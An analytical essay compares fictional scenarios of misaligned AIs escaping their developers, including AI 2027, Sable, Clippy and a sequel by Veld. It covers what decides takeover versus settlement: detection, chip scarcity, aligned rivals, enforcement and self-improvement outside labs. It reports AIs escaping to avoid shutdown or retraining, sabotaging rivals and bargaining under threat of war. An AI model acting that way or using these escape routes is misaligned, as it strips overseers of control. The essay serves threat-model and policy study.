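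| Scenario and ending | Expects shutdown | Escape noticed | Improves itself outside | Source of compute | Rival AI | Goal and attitude to risk | Enforceable promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clippy: takeover | Yes, if anyone notices it | After several days | Within days | Stolen money, hijacked devices | None | Reward; acts in haste | No deal sought |
| ALICE: unfinished | – | At once | Uncertain | Google data centres | – | Unknown | Unknown |
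| U3: takeover | – | No | Mostly inside its developer | OpenEye and outside machines | – | Power; risks a nuclear war | None; it dictates terms |
| Sable: takeover | Expects retraining | No | After three years | 2,000 chips, later the world's | Fears one and sabotages others | Its own goals; patient | No deal sought |
| AI 2027, race ending: takeover | Possible | No escape | Inside OpenBrain | OpenBrain | DeepCent-2, also misaligned | Knowledge and influence; very cautious | Between the AIs |
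| AI 2027, slowdown ending (DeepCent-2): settlement | – | No escape | Inside DeepCent | DeepCent | Safer-4, aligned and ahead | Resources in space; willing to trade | Yes, through Consensus-1 |
| Rogue Replication Timeline (Agent-4): settlement | Yes | Yes | Builds Agent-5 | Outside computers | Consensus-1, aligned | Resources; lies low | Yes, through Consensus-1 |
| Veld's sequel: settlement | Yes | Only when it goes public | Too slowly to keep up | DeepCent, then host governments | Elara-3, aligned | Space; accepts high risks | Chips off, then Consensus-1 |
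| "AI and Leviathan": divided world | – | Yes | Hardly | Infected computers | – | – | – |
| Decentralised proliferation: extinction likely | – | Spreads openly | – | Hardware everywhere | Many | Varied | No enforcer |
| CoCo-Q: takeover after its successor arrives | Expects replacement | No escape | – | Its developer | CoCo-R, its successor | Dominance; cautious | Nobody makes an offer |
| RAND exercise: no ending | Unknown | After the attack | Unknown | Systems worldwide | – | Unknown | No contact |

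In the three stories where an escaped AI wins, nobody identifies it in time. In the three that end in a settlement, the misaligned AI faces an aligned one with more resources, and Consensus-1 enforces the terms. These patterns come from a dozen invented cases and mostly reflect what the writers believe, but they can help identify which premises to change first.

### Taking away the rival

Agent-4 and Deep-2 settle in Veld's story because Elara-3 will soon overtake them. If Elara-3 disappeared in late November 2027 and everything else stayed the same, the two AIs would still have only a 10 per cent chance of a takeover, but that chance could grow as their hosts gave them more weapons and networks. They would have no reason to provoke a crisis while they were weak, or to give up a quarter of space. In his comments for the AI Futures Project, Veld writes that with more time the AIs would have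 exploited whichever fields favour attackers over defenders, and would eventually have taken over.

Removing Elara-3 from the start might prevent the escape as well. The White House would then have no alternative to Agent-4 and might keep it running, as in the race ending of AI 2027.

A misaligned rival wouldn't protect humans either, as DeepCent-2's deal with Agent-5 shows. Veld thinks an aligned AI has two advantages in a contest with a misaligned one. It can tell the truth about itself, which is easier to keep consistent than a lie, and people who believe it will give it compute. But a misaligned AI can break laws and cause harm without asking anyone's permission.

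In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland discussed a race among several companies. He thought more AIs would probably make escape less attractive, since people could use the others to watch for rogue ones. But a misaligned model might have to escape if a competitor's aligned AI could prove it was misaligned. A close rival can therefore cause an escape and also make it less likely to succeed, which is roughly what happens to Agent-4. Lifland also suspected that small leads would widen near the end of the race, because better AIs make the same chips more valuable and a government may favour one company. The number of competitors would then matter less than whether the leader's AI was aligned.

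### Earlier detection and scarcer chips

On its first night outside, Clippy has a single copy on a badly secured server. If the transfer had set off MoogleBook's alarm, somebody could have unplugged that server, and the story would probably have ended there. ALICE's pursuers do get an early warning, but they can't find the copies.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone notices an escape early, and a 20 per cent chance that the authorities can then cut off every copy. Suppression would work 10 per cent of the time. Perfect detection would raise this only to 20 per cent, while raising both chances to 80 per cent would bring it to 64 per cent. The example shows why a government might gain more from keeping track of chips than from another way to detect escapes.

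Scarce compute can also make detection easier. Lifland pointed out that the leading companies control most advanced chips, so an escaped AI could not take over many without somebody noticing. The more widely it spreads, the more likely people are to find it and unite against it.

Scarce chips make an escaped AI easier to suppress, unless governments host it. By mid-November in Veld's story, everyone knows that Agent-4 is loose. The United States controls most of the world's chips but can't switch off data centres in Russia or India. If no government had accepted its offer, Agent-4 would have been left with mining farms, small clouds and whatever criminals could rent. China would still have backed Deep-2, so some settlement with Deep-2 might have followed, but Agent-4 would have had a much weaker claim to a quarter of space.

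In U3's case, OpenEye would have to find the outside copies and also realise that the model in its own data centres was helping them.

### Changing the motive

In Veld's story, Agent-4 would have no need to escape if OpenBrain's safety team had never written its memo. An AI's expectation of being shut down mainly affects whether it escapes. It has less influence on who wins afterwards, since Agent-4 could fail after escaping or take over without leaving OpenBrain.

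CoCo-Q can't make its successor share its goals, which Lifland considered the best reason to escape, but it is too weak to gain much by leaving. A believable offer from its developer could prevent the takeover without making either AI less capable, provided the company's leaders acted on CoCo-Q's confession.

The AI's goals are probably the least certain entry in the table. Lifland told AXRP that, for AI 2027, the team listed many possibilities and forced themselves to choose one, which they thought had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right. He said the assumption of misalignment probably came from the team's existing view. He described himself as "generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well".

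A small difference in an AI's goals can decide whether humans survive. In the race ending, if Consensus-1 cared even slightly about humans, it could use a small share of its resources to move them out of the way of its factories and keep them alive. Humans would still have lost control, so the ending would be a takeover without extinction. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at below 50 per cent.

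Veld's settlement depends more on the AIs' goals. Agent-4 and Deep-2 give up Earth easily because they don't want it. If they wanted it, humans would have nothing to trade that they could give up so easily, and the two sides might fight over what both valued most. If the AIs were risk-averse, they would accept a much smaller share of space and might never threaten a war.

Patience has a less predictable effect. A patient Clippy would spend years growing quietly, which would give people more time to find it. But by the time they did, it might have so much hardware that finding it no longer helped.

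### Removing the enforcer

Without Consensus-1, Veld's treaty would depend indefinitely on switched-off data centres, cut cables and mass surveillance. The economy could not withstand this for long, so the settlement would only pause the conflict for a few months. Once a major country switched its chips back on, Elara-3 would start improving again, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to attack or accept defeat.

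Two readers discussed a related problem on LessWrong, where the AI Futures Project also posted the story. One thought that "ownership" becomes "a funny concept" once AIs control resources directly. The other answered that owning something has always meant being able to direct its use and keep others away, and that Consensus-1's robot police would enforce this for each AI's share of space. If the second reader is right, the percentages in the deal mean very little unless something can enforce them.

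Without the enforcer in the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would have to keep arming against each other. Each might still need its own country's support, which could keep humans alive and useful for longer. But the arms race could also lead to a war that killed most of them.

### Could an escaped AI improve itself?

Clippy trains a successor within days of escaping, but Sable needs three years. The difference affects almost everything else in the table, because an AI that improves quickly can stop depending on hosts, outgrow its rivals and ignore its promises.

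Lifland doubts that an escaped AI could reach superintelligence before the AIs inside the leading companies, because it would have far fewer chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues' figures for OpenBrain support his view. The company's copies of Agent-4 do as much thinking as 15 million people, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because the company lacks the compute to test all their ideas. An escaped AI would have even less compute for experiments.

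A simple model shows how far behind an escaped AI might fall. Suppose it has *c* times as much compute as a company and does research at *c*<sup>*a*</sup> times the company's speed. With 1 per cent as much compute and *a* = ½, it works at a tenth of the company's speed, so it makes 1.2 months of progress while the company makes a year's. If research depends less on compute and *a* is ¼, the AI makes 3.8 months of progress in that time. Nobody knows the right value of *a*, but at any value above zero, an AI with less compute falls further behind if the two sides are otherwise equal.

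Building a successor also requires a way to give it the right goals. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggested to Lifland that if alignment is hard for humans, it will probably be hard for AIs too. In AI 2027, the copies of Agent-3 try to make Agent-4 follow OpenBrain's rules and fail for much the same reasons as the staff. They can't reliably tell success from failure, and the people in charge won't give up enough performance for safety.

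Lifland accepted that the difficulty would partly carry over, and recalled that Agent-4 holds back some capabilities research to gain time for the problem. But he estimated that Agent-4 could put at least a thousand times as much good thinking into it as humans could. Its task might also be easier, because it only has to reproduce goals that training has already produced once. He also mentioned the argument that an AI could change itself gradually and check its goals at each step. Filan noted that developers usually train a new, bigger model from scratch, so gradual change might not be possible. An escaped AI would have less of the thousandfold advantage, since most of that thinking takes place on OpenBrain's chips.

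There are also reasons to expect an escaped AI to progress faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that Agent-4 is still about 4,000 times less efficient with compute than a human brain, so an AI could gain a lot from better algorithms before it needed more hardware. In their story, about half of ordinary AI progress comes from such improvements, and Agent-5 is a smaller model than Agent-4. Hosts could also supply chips for experiments. Lifland thought a staged theft by China might be a promising route, but he warned that a few companies would still own most of the hardware.

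Efficiency gains help the companies too, and they can apply any new method to many more chips than an escaped AI can. An escaped AI is therefore unlikely to overtake a company that keeps racing. Its chances improve if governments stop the companies, because even slow progress on a few hidden machines would then narrow the gap. Players in the AI Futures Project's Washington game saw this danger after they unplugged every AI server.

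An escaped AI may not need to become more capable. Lifland observed that an AI already able to make a biological weapon could use it and then bargain with the survivors, much as U3 does.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the premise for companies as well. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that even recursive self-improvement, in which AIs repeatedly build better AIs, would not lead to superintelligence. Many obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the software, so a better design can't remove them. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with the AI 2027 writers that Asterisk published in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor add that an AI able to match top humans at everything would need feedback from the real world, which limits how fast anyone could build it. If they are right,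 a real escape might look more like the early months of Ånestrand's story than like Clippy's week.

One reader of the joint statement replied that the world is already full of sensors and working AI systems, so feedback may not be scarce. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes strict "speed limits" on AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's estimate in November 2026, that AI accounted for most of a large speed-up at Anthropic, is some evidence against their view. But Anthropic has huge data centres, so its progress is a poor guide to what an AI could do on rented servers.

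### How likely is a detailed story?

A scenario with five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of happening, has a 17 per cent chance of unfolding as written. Its ending may be more likely, because other scenarios can also lead to it. If there are three independent routes to a takeover, each with a 17 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 42 per cent.

But the routes in these stories usually share a beginning. Suppose all three first require a developer to unknowingly train an AI that wants to escape. If that step has a 70 per cent chance, the total probability is 39 per cent. If it has only a 10 per cent chance, the total falls below 6 per cent, and adding more routes that depend on it could never raise the total above 10 per cent. The dispute about Sable's first night therefore matters more than any doubt about how it obtains its chips.

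A story would not be realistic if the most likely event happened at every point. Lifland gave the example of a drastic event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome would never include it, even though it has a 52 per cent chance of happening at least once over two years. He thought AI 2027 probably should have contained more surprises, even though critics could have attacked each one as improbable.

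### Testing a policy with a story

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project defends scenarios mainly as a way to find weaknesses in plans. It gives the example of a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has to choose between running a possibly misaligned Agent-4 and letting China take the lead, and the group can't see how such a law would affect that choice. It also suggests asking how far someone had to distort the main story to make a policy matter.

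They compare the test to requiring a blueprint from a company that wants a construction contract. A blueprint helps eliminate bad bids but doesn't settle who should win, and they likewise don't claim that passing the test proves a policy good. This is a sensible use of a story, even an unlikely one. It works less well if the writer makes the same mistaken assumption that the policy relies on.

A reader of the essay objected to its advice to check whether every actor has done what best serves its interests, arguing that leaders also act on pride and whim. In the reader's example, a public insult from China's president could transform American AI policy without changing either country's incentives. This is a particular problem for Veld's ending, where the White House responds to an attack with restraint and then accepts the loss of three-quarters of space.

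Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of forecasting more broadly. They decline the AI 2027 team's request to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such forecasts make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. They also believe that institutions and political choices could produce radically different futures. As evidence, AI as Normal Technology cites Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say those about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo has conceded the latter.

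That record is a problem for escape scenarios, because their early chapters depend on what AIs can do, but their endings depend on whether governments notice, shelter, believe or fight the AIs. Writers may therefore be least reliable about the endings, which readers most want to know.

Lifland has defended the practice against another critic, the blogger titotal, accepting several corrections to the AI 2027 forecasts but rejecting nearly all of the arguments against making them. The best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor may be that refusing to write a scenario makes some of their own assumptions hard to examine. They think people can control advanced AIs without aligning them, and without much difficulty. In the joint statement published by Asterisk, the AI 2027 writers agree about weaker systems but expect controls other than alignment to fail as AIs become superhuman. A scenario in which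 Agent-4 stays misaligned but under control would at least show which safeguards have to hold, and for how long.

### When similar endings aren't independent

Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners are more likely to anchor on an initial estimate when they use a single scenario. Reading several scenarios helps only if their writers reached their conclusions independently.

All three settlements in the table use Consensus-1. Veld says in his comments that he "stole" it from AI 2027, and Lifland and Kokotajlo helped him plot his story. Ånestrand also started from AI 2027, so the agreement among the three settlements is little evidence that real conflicts would end this way. Veld's failure to make two other endings work is slightly more informative.

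The AI 2027 team had a similar experience. Lifland says they tried for some time to write a hopeful ending in which alignment took much longer than a few months to solve, but they couldn't make the international politics believable. The group's later *AI 2040: Plan A* does include a long slowdown, because it describes what its writers hope governments will do. The earlier failure therefore came partly from what the team had allowed themselves to assume.

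Long stories are also hard to correct. As publication approached, the AI 2027 team began to think that several American companies might stay nearly level, but they kept OpenBrain's large lead because changing it would have affected every later chapter. Veld tested a closer race the following year.

Other methods avoid some of these problems. RAND gave different groups the same crisis, which makes it easier to tell a common reaction from one peculiar to a single group. GO-Science expects the real future to combine elements of all five of its narratives. A reader of Veld's story proposed writing a separate version for each real company that might take the lead. Writers could similarly vary the premises in the table one at a time, without seeing one another's endings. Lifland had wanted AI 2027 to inspire strong alternatives, but he told AXRP that the submissions were less exciting than he had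 hoped.
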